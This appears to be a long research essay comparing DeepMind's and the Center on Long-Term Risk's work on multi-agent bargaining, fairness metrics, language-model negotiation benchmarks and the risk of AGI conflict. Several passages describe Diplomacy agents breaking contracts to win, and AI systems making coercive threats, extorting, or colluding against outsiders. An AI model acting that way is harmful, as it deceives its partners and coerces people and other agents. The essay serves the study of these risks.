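Only one pairing collapsed, scoring 0.12. Its score rose to 0.69 if the second agent became flexible, and to 0.91 if the first did. The two rigid agents scored 0.92 when they swapped rules, so different welfare functions did not always lead to conflict. This is probably because the cooperation coin favoured the first player. An agent that values equality would then let its partner take some disagreement coins, but a partner that cares only about the total wouldn't ask for any.

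### The cost of flexibility

A flexible agent is easy to exploit. If it will accept either welfare function and its partner will accept only one, the partner's always wins. The concert game shows what this does to incentives. Suppose that each friend can send an assistant that insists on the concert that friend prefers, or one that accepts either and picks at random until the two match. If the assistants lose no time in matching, the payoffs are:

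| | Second insists on Stravinsky | Second accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| First insists on Bach | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| First accepts either | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

These payoffs have the same structure as Chicken, with insisting in place of driving on. Stastny and colleagues write that replacing one welfare function with a list that includes it leaves neither player worse off. That is true here if the partner is rigid, since both friends go from 0 to 2, but if the partner is flexible, the first friend would drop from 4 to 3. Norm-adaptive agents therefore reduce the original problem, but their designers still have a reason to make them stubborn.

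Stastny and colleagues also show a limit on how well two agents can do while each holds out for its own preferred norm. Suppose that going to Bach every time and going to Stravinsky every time are both equilibria. If the first friend's assistant could get more than 2 by holding out for Bach against a partner committed to Stravinsky, it would gain by deviating, so always going to Stravinsky would not be an equilibrium. The first friend can therefore get at most 2 from such a clash and, by the same argument, the second can get at most 1. This limit applies even if the assistants can talk to each other. An agent that did better than this against every kind of partner would not be playing an equilibrium strategy, so some partner could take advantage of it.

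DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé later designed renegotiation programs to secure exactly these amounts, because 2 and 1 are the lowest payoffs that each friend could get from any efficient outcome. Less careful agents can do much worse. If each assistant treats the other's first unexpected choice as a violation and responds with the harshest available punishment forever, the first will always go to Bach and the second will always go to Stravinsky, so they will never meet again.

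The experiments also left out some of the hardest parts of real bargaining. They involved only two players, who knew each other's rewards, whereas real negotiators have reasons to misrepresent what they want. The researchers wrote the list of welfare functions by hand. Agents might also agree about fairness but disagree about the facts, such as how likely the other side is to carry out a threat. To address this last problem, CLR suggested that agents could first agree on an explicit model of their situation, including what each should initially believe about the other's private information.

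Developers could also agree on a bargaining standard before they release their systems. Torges suggests making developers more aware of the problem and helping them reach agreements, perhaps even to build a system jointly. Developers with different ideas of fairness would then have to bargain over the standard, but at least they would do so before their systems could do any damage.

### Rival conventions at DeepMind

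DeepMind did study some games with more than one cooperative outcome. Some versions of Wolfpack had the payoffs of Chicken, which is also a bargaining problem. A year before Stastny and colleagues' paper, *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) studied agents that all gained from cooperating but wanted to cooperate in different ways.

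In Köster and colleagues' game, 24 agents share a field of 685 berry plants in five colours. In the standard version, an agent earns a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Agents can replant unripe berries in a different colour, and can zap one another out of the game for 200 steps. Berries ripen much faster when more of the field is the same colour, so everyone benefits if the whole field is one colour, but groups with different favourites disagree about which. Köster and colleagues prove that each single-colour field is Pareto-optimal and, as long as nobody's preference is too strong, an equilibrium. They note that with two groups and two colours, the game is strategically equivalent to Bach or Stravinsky.

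When the field started out entirely yellow, four groups with different tastes soon learned to leave it that way. They did no replanting or zapping, and ate as many berries as a population with no disagreement. When the five colours started out equally common, four equal groups replanted over one another's work, zapped one another more and ate much less.

Unequal groups did better. In a longer experiment, the groups had 11, 5, 4 and 4 members, and the largest preferred red. Each group first planted its own colour. Then the blue group began planting red, and later the yellow group did too. These agents had learned to work for a convention that was not their first choice, since it was better than having none.

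Even agents that all preferred the same colour got only about 58% of the field to one colour. Beyond that point, each did better by eating berries and leaving the planting to others. This free-riding is an ordinary social dilemma inside the bargaining problem, and CLR's concert game has no such dilemma.

These results partly answer CLR. Agents can settle a conflict between conventions by trial and error, without welfare functions or negotiation. But fairness had little to do with which convention won. The largest group usually had the advantage, although a group of 8 with very strong preferences could move the population away from the colour favoured by a group of 16. Between equal groups, the brightest colour won because the agents' neural networks responded more strongly to it.

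The agents had also learned together, which one experiment suggests was important. Köster and colleagues trained 12 neural networks with different tastes and drew the 24 players for each game from them at random, so some games had unusually many players who liked a particular colour. The agents could have earned more by adopting whichever convention suited the current group, but they didn't learn to. Köster and colleagues compare such habits to those of two people rowing a boat, who must find a new rhythm by trial and error when the wind changes. An AI system that first meets a competitor's system in an important negotiation may not have enough time for trial and error.

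### Negotiated agreements in Diplomacy

DeepMind's later work on the board game Diplomacy let agents negotiate before they acted. Seven players compete for control of a map of Europe and need one another's help to advance. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) gave agents that could already play without communicating two ways to make contracts. One let a pair of agents agree not to attack each other on the next turn, and the other let them agree on every move each would make.

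A player may have between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal actions in a turn, so the agents could not check every possible contract. They sampled promising moves, simulated what would follow, and scored each detailed contract by Nash's rule, which multiplies the two sides' gains in their chance of winning. To estimate what each side would get without the deal, they considered the deals that side might make with other players. Agents that could negotiate detailed contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not, and those that could negotiate peace contracts won up to 1.56 times as often.

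This is much better evidence that AI agents can bargain successfully in a complicated setting than a matrix game provides. But the agents all used Nash's rule and estimated their chances with the same neural networks, so they had no reason to disagree about what was fair and little reason to disagree about the facts. If two agents would accept either of two contracts but preferred different ones, the protocol chose one at random. A single research team had set the common standard, whereas CLR hoped that rival developers would negotiate one.

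Kramár and colleagues focused on a different problem, broken promises. Agents that broke contracts when it suited them won two or three times as often as agents that always kept them. This advantage was much smaller when the other agents responded by trying to lower the offender's chance of winning. The researchers then tuned a contract-breaking agent to do as well as possible against six of these punishers. It kept at least 99.7% of its contracts, usually waited until late in the game to break one, and won at most 1.7% more often than the punishers did.

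Punishment worked well here because a contract specified the allowed moves, so violations were unmistakable. In the bargaining version of Coins, the agents had no contract and punished partners who were trying to be fair. Punishment can enforce an agreement the parties have already made, but it doesn't help them choose between fair agreements and may prevent them from reaching one.

### Language models in bargaining games

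These agents learned from scratch, except for the Diplomacy players, which began by imitating human games. Large language models begin with much more in common, because they learn from human writing and then from human feedback. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* notes that this gives them human-like social norms before any training on games. Two companies' models might therefore agree on a fair compromise more easily than two LOLA agents would, but they might also inherit people's disagreements about fairness.

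GPT-4 coordinated poorly in early tests. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), it played repeated rounds of Battle of the Sexes, an older name for Bach or Stravinsky. People who play this game many times tend to take turns, but GPT-4 mostly kept choosing its own favourite, even with a partner programmed to alternate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that coordination improved significantly with SCoT, a prompting method that has the model predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

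Some later models coordinated better without this help. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), pairs of language models coordinated more over repeated rounds. By the end, Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, but Llama 3.1 405B still largely failed to coordinate.

In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), communication consistently improved coordination in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4o coordinated better when it could not communicate. This fits CLR's view that the two games pose different problems, although there were fewer trials of Battle of the Sexes, and the results varied a lot between languages.

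Cross-play between language models complicates the contrast that Stastny and colleagues drew. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on every pairing of four models in four games. In the concert game, pairs that included the smallest model failed to take turns. Among the larger models, the outcome depended on each model's player position rather than on which model it was, although this may partly reflect a habit of choosing the first option listed. But the smallest model also prevented cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where larger models that always cooperated with copies of themselves ended up in mutual defection with it. Having a single cooperative outcome makes cooperation between unfamiliar agents easier only if both have already learned to cooperate.

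*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared models from different providers on games including Battle of the Sexes, with payoffs of 10 and 7, or 7 and 10. As the title indicates, the models differed much more in how they cooperated than in how they competed. Because the Battle of the Sexes payoffs are symmetric, taking turns is fair by any impartial rule. The game can therefore show that a model misses an obvious compromise, but not that it can handle a dispute without one.

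*From Chats to Markets* (2026) gave models a harder test, with 160 realistic buying and selling tasks. The models reached agreements easily, but seldom good ones. Claude's deals were close to Pareto-optimal 21.2% of the time and GPT-5.4's 14.5%, and only about 8% of either model's deals were both efficient and fair. A deal counted as fair if the product of the two sides' shares of the maximum possible gain was at least 0.2, so neither side could take more than about 72% of the gain in an efficient deal. Because it uses this product, the fairness test is a version of Nash's rule, and a different rule could give different results.

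Other tests judge outcomes by the players' total payoff. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 leading models 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on games such as Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models failed to choose the socially beneficial action in 39% of cases. *The multi-agent minefield*, a post that appears to describe the same benchmark, says that the models played copies of themselves and that the best outcome was the one with the highest total payoff. Such a test would never pair two models that disagreed about whether to maximise the total or protect the worst-off player.

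Some evidence suggests that language models err on the side of flexibility. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people, language models and agents programmed to maximise their expected gain played the same trading game. People made concessions for the sake of fairness, the programmed agents often rejected offers, and the language models accepted most offers. Total gains could be similar even when behaviour was very different. A model that accepts most offers will rarely deadlock, but its owner may get a worse deal whenever the other side's model has learned to insist on its own terms.

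## How each group measured success

The two groups chose measures of success that matched their worries, and whether a model that accepts most offers counts as a good negotiator depends on the measure. DeepMind's researchers worried at first that selfish learners would ruin a shared resource, and later that agents that cooperated in training would fail with unfamiliar partners. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) worried that separately built systems would be unable to agree.

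### Four measures for a shared orchard

Perolat, Leibo and colleagues studied resources such as fisheries and groundwater, which many people can use and each user depletes, in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). Their game was the original version of Harvest, in which a patch of apples never recovers once players strip it bare. Players could fire a beam that removed its target for 25 time steps, whereas in the 2018 version they could fine one another.

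An agent playing alone learned to harvest sustainably, and its reward was a good measure of its progress. But in a group, an agent could become more skilled while everyone's reward fell. Perolat and colleagues therefore tracked four measures of the group, averaged over many games. In the formulas below, N is the number of agents, T the number of steps in a game, Rᵢ the total reward of agent i, and tᵢ the average time at which agent i collected its rewards.

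| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Σ Rᵢ / T | Total reward per step |
| Equality | 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ \|Rᵢ − Rⱼ\| / (2N Σ Rᵢ) | 1 if all agents earn the same, lower if some earn more |
| Sustainability | Σ tᵢ / N | Higher if apples last until late in the game |
| Peace | (NT − steps lost to the beam) / T | Average number of agents still in play |

If two agents collect 30 and 10 apples, the differences between them sum to 40, because each pair is counted twice. Equality is then 1 − 40/160 = 0.75. If twelve agents play for 1,000 steps and hit one another 120 times, they lose a total of 3,000 steps, or 25 per hit. Peace is then (12,000 − 3,000)/1,000 = 9.

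In the first of three phases, which lasted about 900 games, the agents wandered around a full orchard and did well without much skill. They found no use for the beam and soon stopped firing it, so the peace measure rose. In the second phase, they became so good at finding apples that they stripped the orchard about halfway through each game. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

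After about 1,500 games, efficiency and sustainability began to recover, eventually slightly passing their original levels, while peace kept falling. The agents had learned to knock one another out of the game, first when apples were scarce and later even when they were plentiful. This left fewer harvesters at any one time, so the apples could grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably. Total reward alone would not have revealed that violence caused the recovery.

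Equality could also be low on maps with walled areas that a single agent could defend, because the first agent to learn how to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. Late in training, an agent that used the beam always earned more than one that didn't, so the equilibrium was for everyone to use it. The group would have collected the most if seven of its members had not used the beam.

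These measures suit researchers worried about overuse, inequality and low-level conflict. They can't detect a failed negotiation, because the agents had no way to negotiate. Perolat and colleagues point out that people usually manage shared resources by bargaining, building consensus and appealing to officials, and that the agents "can't do anything like that".

### Melting Pot: performance with strangers

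*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a suite of tests for groups of agents. Its opening example is a maker of self-driving cars, whose cars must share the road with human drivers and competitors' cars. The maker doesn't know in advance whether its own cars will be a small minority or most of the traffic. This is a harder problem than the one in the orchard, where the agents had all learned together.

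Melting Pot separates the physical environment, or substrate, from the other players in it. Agents can train in the substrate for as long as their designers like. In the test, they can no longer learn, and they meet a background population of players they have never encountered. The researchers trained these background players to behave in particular ways. One in Cleanup, for instance, cleans the river only if others do.

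The main measure is the average return of the m agents under test:

average return = (1/m) Σ E[Rᵢ]

The sum leaves out the background players. In "resident" tests, the agents under test are the majority, and the tests often measure whether they keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar players are present. In "visitor" tests, they are the minority and may have to learn the conventions the other players follow. A third kind of test fills every place with copies of one agent to show what would happen if everyone behaved as it does.

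The 2021 version had 21 environments and about 85 tests. The researchers trained three types of agent for a billion steps in each environment, and also trained "prosocial" versions that shared all their rewards. In Bach or Stravinsky and Stag Hunt, two of the prosocial types did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts, but their test scores were closer to those of an agent acting at random. They had trained only with cooperators, so they had not learned to deal with players who took advantage of them, a weakness that training rewards could not have revealed.

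Selfishness did not work in every game either. In Cleanup, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random ones. In a game about chemical reactions, some agents had learned specialised jobs and relied on others to do the rest, which became a different problem when they were tested with identical copies of themselves.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 environments and 250 tests, and added full support for games in which players have different roles. One test uses a version of the berry game from the previous section. Four agents that prefer red berries join twelve background players who always plant green. The four do best if they plant green too, because a field of one colour ripens faster. This is close to the problem of rival conventions that concerned CLR, but easier, because the majority has already settled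 which convention will win.

### What a Melting Pot score means

Returns in different games are not comparable, so the researchers put them on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

An agent that acts at random usually gets the lowest return, and an "exploiter", an agent trained on the test itself to maximize its own return, usually gets the highest.

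The exploiter and the random agent, which set the top and bottom of the scale, were both sometimes poor reference points. In 16 tests of the expanded suite, the original exploiter did no better than the random agent, although the researchers found a much stronger replacement for five of them. In Coins, the random agent lost so many points that all the other agents' normalized scores looked high. Suppose it scores −100, the exploiter scores 10, and two agents that never cooperate score 0. Those two get a normalized score of (0 + 100)/(10 + 100) = 0.91, which looks like near-perfect cooperation. Agapiou and colleagues watched their agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate in Coins.

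The rankings were also unstable. The simplest of the three types of agent came last on average in 2021, but an updated version came first in 2022. The researchers attributed this mainly to a component they had added to help it handle rewards of very different sizes. That component has little to do with social skill, so a higher Melting Pot average may reflect better learning in general. Results from individual tests, such as the prosocial agents' failures, are easier to interpret.

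### CLR's measures: separate training and several standards of fairness

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also wanted to test agents with unfamiliar partners, specifically systems that another developer had trained for the same situation. They proposed judging a learning algorithm by its cross-play score, which is roughly the average performance of agents from separate runs of that algorithm when they are paired. A more general version also lets the runs use different welfare functions.

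Suppose an algorithm is run four times, and each run produces a pair of concert-going assistants. Two pairs always go to Bach and two always go to Stravinsky, so each pair does perfectly by itself. In cross-play, the first assistant from each run meets the second assistant from every other run. Only one of its three new partners shares its habit, so two-thirds of the meetings fail. A background population that always went to Bach would not pose this problem in the same way, because an agent could do well by fitting in, whereas in cross-play both sides have habits of their own.

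Averaging the results requires some way to score them, and the choice of a single welfare function would decide the dispute about fairness in advance. Stastny and colleagues therefore gave full credit to any outcome that was best by at least one accepted standard. Their normalised score for an outcome π is

score(π) = max over w in W of [w(π) − w(d)] / [w* − w(d)]

W is the list of accepted welfare functions, w* is the highest value of w that the players could achieve, and d is the outcome when cooperation fails. Here is the score for the asymmetric concert game, if W contains the sum of payoffs and the payoff of the worst-off player:

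| Outcome | Payoffs | By the sum | By the worst-off player | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4, 1 | 5/5 = 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 2/2 = 1 | 1 |
| Fair coin | 3, 1.5 | 4.5/5 = 0.9 | 1.5/2 = 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Different concerts | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Average return would be 2.5 for Bach and 2 for Stravinsky, because it is the utilitarian sum of payoffs divided by the number of players. The normalised score is the same for both outcomes and falls only when the players fail to coordinate, which is what CLR wanted to detect.

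The score still depends on which rules are on the list. The fair coin scores 0.9 here, but it would score 1 if the list also included Nash's product rule, which favours it. With a long enough list, almost any efficient outcome would score 1. That is reasonable for measuring whether agents can agree, but it makes the score nearly useless for judging whether one of them was treated unfairly.

### The size of the worst outcome

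Neither group's measures recorded how bad the worst outcome was. This gap is more serious for CLR, which studied conflict mainly because a single failure could be catastrophic.

An average can hide a rare disaster. Suppose one group of agents earns 10 in 99 games out of 100 and loses 400 in the other, while a second group earns 5 every time. The first group's average is 5.9, so it ranks higher. Melting Pot's main measure also leaves out any harm to the background players. Leibo and colleagues recognised this omission and proposed extra measures of how much the background players earn and how equally they share it. These are also averages, so they can hide rare disasters too. In Chicken, prosocial agents greatly increased the background players' earnings but made them slightly less equal, probably because only some of those players found a generous partner to exploit.

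The normalised score has a different problem. Take Clifton's version of Chicken, in which both drivers get 0 if they swerve and −10 if they crash. Suppose that two agents crash once in a hundred games and otherwise both swerve. If a crash counts as the failure outcome d, the sum of payoffs gives

(−0.2 + 20)/(0 + 20) = 0.99.

If each driver loses a million in a crash instead, the agents lose 20,000 between them in an average game, and the score is still 0.99. Because the disaster defines the zero point, its size cancels out. Stastny and colleagues used mild failures, such as missing a concert or collecting no coins, as their zero points, so the problem did not affect their conclusions. It would matter a lot if someone used the same score to compare a failed business deal with a war.

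The score would also fail to detect successful extortion. In Clifton's example of a threat, the target and the threatener get −5 and 5 if the target gives in, −10 and −2 if the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, and 0 each if nobody makes a threat. The payoffs sum to 0 both when the target gives in and when there is no threat. With the carried-out threat as the zero point, successful extortion therefore scores (0 + 12)/(0 + 12) = 1, the maximum. The rule that looks at the worst-off player would give it only 0.5, but the score uses the more favourable of the two.

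Stastny and colleagues studied disagreements about fairness rather than extortion. Their agents could punish a partner for its past behaviour, but could not announce what they would do if the partner refused a demand. The cross-play results therefore provide little evidence about CLR's greatest fear, which was whether separately trained agents would make threats, believe them or carry them out.

Researchers had a practical reason to start with the frequency of failure. The expected harm from conflict depends on how often bargaining fails and how much harm each failure does. Researchers can learn something about the frequency from toy games, but not much about the severity, because they choose the payoffs themselves.

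### The Concordia contest

Researchers from both groups later worked on a test for language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Leibo and Clifton, reported the results of a 2024 contest.

Concordia is a simulator in which agents say in ordinary language what they want to do, and a "game master" works out what happens. The contest had five kinds of situation:

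- merchants haggle over the price of fruit
- friends choose which pub to go to
- workers decide whether to strike
- two villages try to form an alliance against raiders
- contestants on a reality show play games such as Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, with time to talk before they choose.

As in Melting Pot, agents played with unfamiliar partners, sometimes as the majority of the group and sometimes as the minority. The best entries then played one another, adding a form of cross-play between agents designed by different teams.

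The score was based on the share of players who followed jointly cooperative strategies. The organisers designed the situations so that they knew beforehand which strategies counted as cooperative. They say this let them avoid comparing different people's welfare. They did not have to choose between measuring total welfare and measuring the welfare of the worst-off player, but they also could not use the score to study a dispute about what cooperation requires. CLR had made much the same complaint about social dilemmas.

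The 25 teams that entered did not do very well, averaging 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Before the contest, the organisers had labelled each situation with the skills they thought it required. The average agent's expected score fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for each of these skills a situation required: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the rational agent mainly in their skill at persuasion.

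These numbers are a poor guide to what language models can do now. Every team had to use Gemma 2, a small model with 9 billion parameters, and could design only the code around it, such as the agent's memory and the steps it followed before acting. This made the contest fair and cheap, but the model sometimes failed to produce a meaningful answer. Several teams reported much higher scores in the practice situations than in the 14 new ones used for the final evaluation. This gap supports testing agents with strangers, although it may also mean that the teams had tuned their agents too closely to the practice situations.

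### Failed deals, commitments and threats in 2026

Newer benchmarks measure some of what earlier ones missed. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 language-model agents negotiate prices with a simulated buyer or seller whose limits the researchers knew but the agents did not. The researchers could therefore count the deals an agent failed to reach when both sides could have gained, and the deals it accepted when no price would have benefited both.

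They also measured how much of the available gain each agent won. If a buyer would pay up to 100 and a seller would accept 60, the gain is 40, and a buyer who pays 70 wins three-quarters of it. An agent's overall result is the share of possible deals it closes multiplied by its average share of the gain in those deals. The leading models closed nearly every deal they could but differed in how much they won, so the rate of agreement alone would have barely distinguished them.

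Some of the simulated opponents bargained very aggressively, but none could do harm by walking away, because a failed negotiation was worth zero to both sides. In CLR's models of conflict, failure can mean war. TERMS-Bench is therefore a useful measure of how well agents bargain over commercial stakes, but it provides little evidence about coercion.

*CoopEval* (2026) tests six models on four social dilemmas to compare four ways of sustaining cooperation, including repeated play in which the players remember one another's moves. Its use of social dilemmas makes it closer to DeepMind's early work than to CLR's bargaining problems.

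The high-stakes scenarios of Cobben and colleagues come closer to measuring disasters. The main results score each model by total payoff when it plays a copy of itself. The researchers also checked two other welfare functions: the payoff of the worst-off player and a version of Nash's product. All three gave the same best outcomes in 90% of scenarios and differed only in Chicken. The benchmark contains only symmetric games, which leave much less room for reasonable standards to conflict, so this agreement doesn't necessarily make CLR's worry about rival standards less important. When different models played together, scores were 6 percentage points lower on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

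Cobben and colleagues also tested whether messages, binding contracts and other arrangements would help. A trusted mediator who privately advised both sides raised the share of socially best choices by 31 percentage points. In Chicken, however, contracts raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6% to 38%, and messages raised it to 26%. Models often drove straight on when told that the other side would swerve. The Chicken results are some of the most direct evidence for Clifton's warning that tools for making commitments can cause conflict as well as prevent it. But the prompts only described these arrangements, so the results may depend on how the models understood them. Each scenario also has a severity rating from 1 to 10, but the main score counts every failure equally.

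The most direct test of threats is *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), by Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, some of whom had worked on CLR's proposals. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a harmless substitute that would cost the threatener just as much. For example, a rival might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking someone's business, and the substitute would be a threat to burn $100. As with the harmless button in Clifton's example, the agent must be as likely to give in to the substitute as to the ordinary threat.

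The researchers compared four ways of producing this behaviour. Simply explaining the idea to the model in a prompt worked worst. Training the model on examples worked much better, and so did a method with three separate steps:

1. The model decides whether a message contains a substitute threat.
2. If so, it rewrites the message as the corresponding ordinary threat.
3. A fresh copy of the conversation, with no mention of surrogate goals, responds to the rewritten version.

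The last step prevents the model from refusing just because it knows the threat is harmless. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects, which the researchers checked for using pointless threats, ordinary situations in which someone might waste money, and standard ability tests. They did this because an agent that always cared about burnt money would be a nuisance to its owner.

This is much closer to CLR's original concern than a missed concert is. But it measures only whether an agent treats two threats alike, not how much damage follows when the agent refuses. The scenarios also have no live opponent who must decide whether the surrogate goal is genuine.

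## Would more capable AI systems avoid conflict by themselves?

An AI system far more capable than the ones Oesterheld and colleagues tested might not need people to teach it surrogate goals. War leaves both sides worse off than some deal they could have made, and a system clever enough to wage a devastating war may also be able to find that deal. If so, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was working on a problem that progress in AI will solve anyway.

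Neither group expected more capable AI systems to avoid conflict automatically. Dafoe, Graepel and others argued in *Nature* in 2021 that cooperative skill is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other research. They expected the skill, once developed, to do more good than harm, whereas CLR's researchers feared that parts of it would make threats more effective.

### The dangers each group had in mind

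Dafoe and colleagues introduce their 2020 programme with two examples. The first is traffic, where a driver waiting for a parking space may block the road because any car allowed past could take the space. Everyone would get home sooner if the other drivers could credibly promise not to take it. The second is pandemic preparedness. COVID-19 killed millions and caused tens of trillions of dollars in damage, yet countries still struggle to prepare together for the next pandemic. To do so, they would have to agree on who pays for vaccine research, tell one another about outbreaks, and keep promises to share supplies in a crisis.

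In both examples, as in DeepMind's game in which players overharvest apples, most of the loss is a benefit that nobody gets. The paper also lists nuclear war among the world's cooperation problems, but in that case the parties are governments, and AI might help them. In CLR's scenarios, the parties are very capable AI systems, and one may deliberately cause harm to win a concession.

### The broad-competence hypothesis

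Cooperative skills have other uses, as Dafoe and colleagues admit. Understanding what a rival needs helps an agent find a deal, but understanding the rival's weaknesses helps it extort one. An agent that learns to sound honest can lie more convincingly. A device that makes promises credible can do the same for threats. Cooperation can also hurt outsiders, as when firms fix prices. (Such collusion is one of the three main kinds of failure described by Hammond et al. (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*.)

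Dafoe and his co-authors nevertheless propose, as a starting hypothesis, that "large and broadly distributed increases in cooperative competence" tend to make people better off overall. They give three arguments:

1. Cooperation benefits those who cooperate, by definition. Harm to outsiders is a side effect, and the direct benefits will often outweigh it if many people gain the skill.
2. Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out. If two chess players both take lessons, neither starts winning much more often. Gains in cooperative skill add up, because everyone benefits from having better partners.
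3. Large cooperative structures seem to have done better than small parasitic ones. Single cells gave way to organisms, and tribes to cities and then states.

The first argument depends on who gains the skill, but the paper doesn't specify to what extent. The second bears most directly on CLR's concerns, because it implies that better threats need not make anyone worse off. The third is weak evidence about welfare, since many states grew by conquest and a structure can spread without being good for its members.

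### Do gains in coercive skill cancel out?

Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that the chess comparison works best for coercion that merely moves wealth from one party to another. For destructive weapons, they appeal to deterrence. They argue that nuclear weapons have not led to more destruction because leaders who have them are much more careful with each other.

Clifton's version of Chicken shows how strong this argument can be, since making the crash worse also makes it rarer. If a crash costs each driver C, they crash once in C² games in the equilibrium where both randomise, and the expected loss to each driver is

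C × 1/C² = 1/C.

If the harm from a crash rises from 10 to 1,000, each driver's expected loss therefore falls from 0.1 to 0.001 per game. The drivers in this game are safer on average with the deadlier cars because deterrence more than offsets the extra destructive power.

But this assumes that nobody ever crashes by mistake. Suppose a faulty sensor or misread signal causes a crash once in 10,000 games, whatever the drivers intend. If each driver loses C in a crash, their average loss from accidents is C/10,000 per game. That is a negligible 0.001 when C is 10, but 100 when C is a million. Deterrence reduces the crashes that drivers choose to risk, but has much less effect on accidental ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists such errors as a cause of conflict and gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty when a warning system falsely reported an American missile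 launch.

The nuclear record is also too short to settle the matter. If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of 80 years without one would still be about 45%.

Deterrence is also limited in CLR's worst scenarios because the two sides are not equally vulnerable. A threat to cause suffering puts pressure on a system only if that system cares about suffering. If both systems become better at making threats, the indifferent one gains more. Their improvements therefore don't cancel out as the chess players' lessons do, since the chess players play the same game with the same pieces.

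The argument that more capable AI systems would avoid conflict by themselves is reasonable for ordinary haggling, but much less so for rare, very destructive threats. Dafoe and his co-authors were already looking for skills that help cooperation more than coercion. They suggest that simple talk may be one such skill, since a listener can ignore a channel that only does harm. Contracts that need both sides' consent may be safer than devices that let one side commit itself alone.

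### Four causes of conflict

In 2022 CLR published an analysis of when its own research would be worth doing. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, consider conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AI systems with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. They give two necessary conditions for technical work on conflict to matter:

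1. AGIs would not always avoid conflict by themselves, even though it destroys resources. Either some of them would not regard the conflict as a loss, or they would become able to fight before they became able to avoid fighting.
2. Alignment, in the sense of AI systems trying to do what their overseers want, would either not be enough to prevent conflict or not be necessary for reducing it.

The analysis sets aside wars that the overseers themselves want, because a better-designed AI system would not prevent those.

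The first condition depends on why rational agents fight at all. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, builds on Fearon's explanations of war and arrives at four main causes. (Indivisible stakes appear only in an appendix.)

| Cause | Example | Would better disclosure and commitment remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | A country offers too little because it underestimates its rival's army | Yes, if the rival can safely prove its strength |
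| Commitment problems | A declining country attacks before its rival grows stronger | Yes, if the rival can bind itself not to exploit its future strength |
| Miscoordination | Two sides bind themselves to demands that cannot both be met | No |
| Conflict-seeking preferences | One side enjoys the other's losses | No |

Advanced AI systems might be extremely good at disclosing information and making commitments. A system could give a rival a copy of itself to inspect, or two systems could jointly build a successor whose only goal is to carry out their treaty. In private communication with CLR's researchers, Dafoe used the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the optimistic view that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI.

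Clifton gives three reasons to doubt that these abilities would arrive in time or work well enough. Building a more transparent successor might be slow, and a system that stopped to do it could fall behind its rivals. Early AGIs might also be able to start a devastating war before they can redesign themselves, in which case they would be little better than people at solving these problems. Finally, a very complex system's willingness to fight might be hard to summarise, so a rival could discover it only by running resource-intensive simulations.

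Perfect credibility might solve commitment problems, but partial progress toward it could make things worse. In Clifton's earlier example of extortion, the target loses 5 by giving in and 10 if the threatener carries out the threat. A target that sees a one-in-three chance of this should refuse, since it expects to lose only 3.3. If better commitment technology raises the chance to two in three, the expected loss from refusing rises to 6.7 and the target should give in. Because threats are now more likely to succeed, more agents will make them. Some targets will refuse anyway, perhaps because they have committed to never giving in, and some of the threats against them will be carried out.

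### Sharing secrets safely

The best theoretical support for the optimistic view comes from CLR itself. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023) show how agents with a strong ability to make commitments and disclose information could avoid conflict caused by private information.

In their main example, two countries dispute a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 10, each country would lose 2 by fighting, whoever wins, and country B would win with probability 0.3 if its army is weak and 0.7 if it is strong. Country B then expects to gain 1 from war if its army is weak and 5 if it is strong. Country A doesn't know whether B's army is weak or strong, and makes a single offer.

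An offer of 5 secures peace in either case and leaves country A with 5. An offer of 1 leaves it with 9 if country B is weak. But a strong country B would fight, and country A would then expect only 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1. If p is the probability that country B is strong, the low offer is worth

9(1 − p) + 1p = 9 − 8p,

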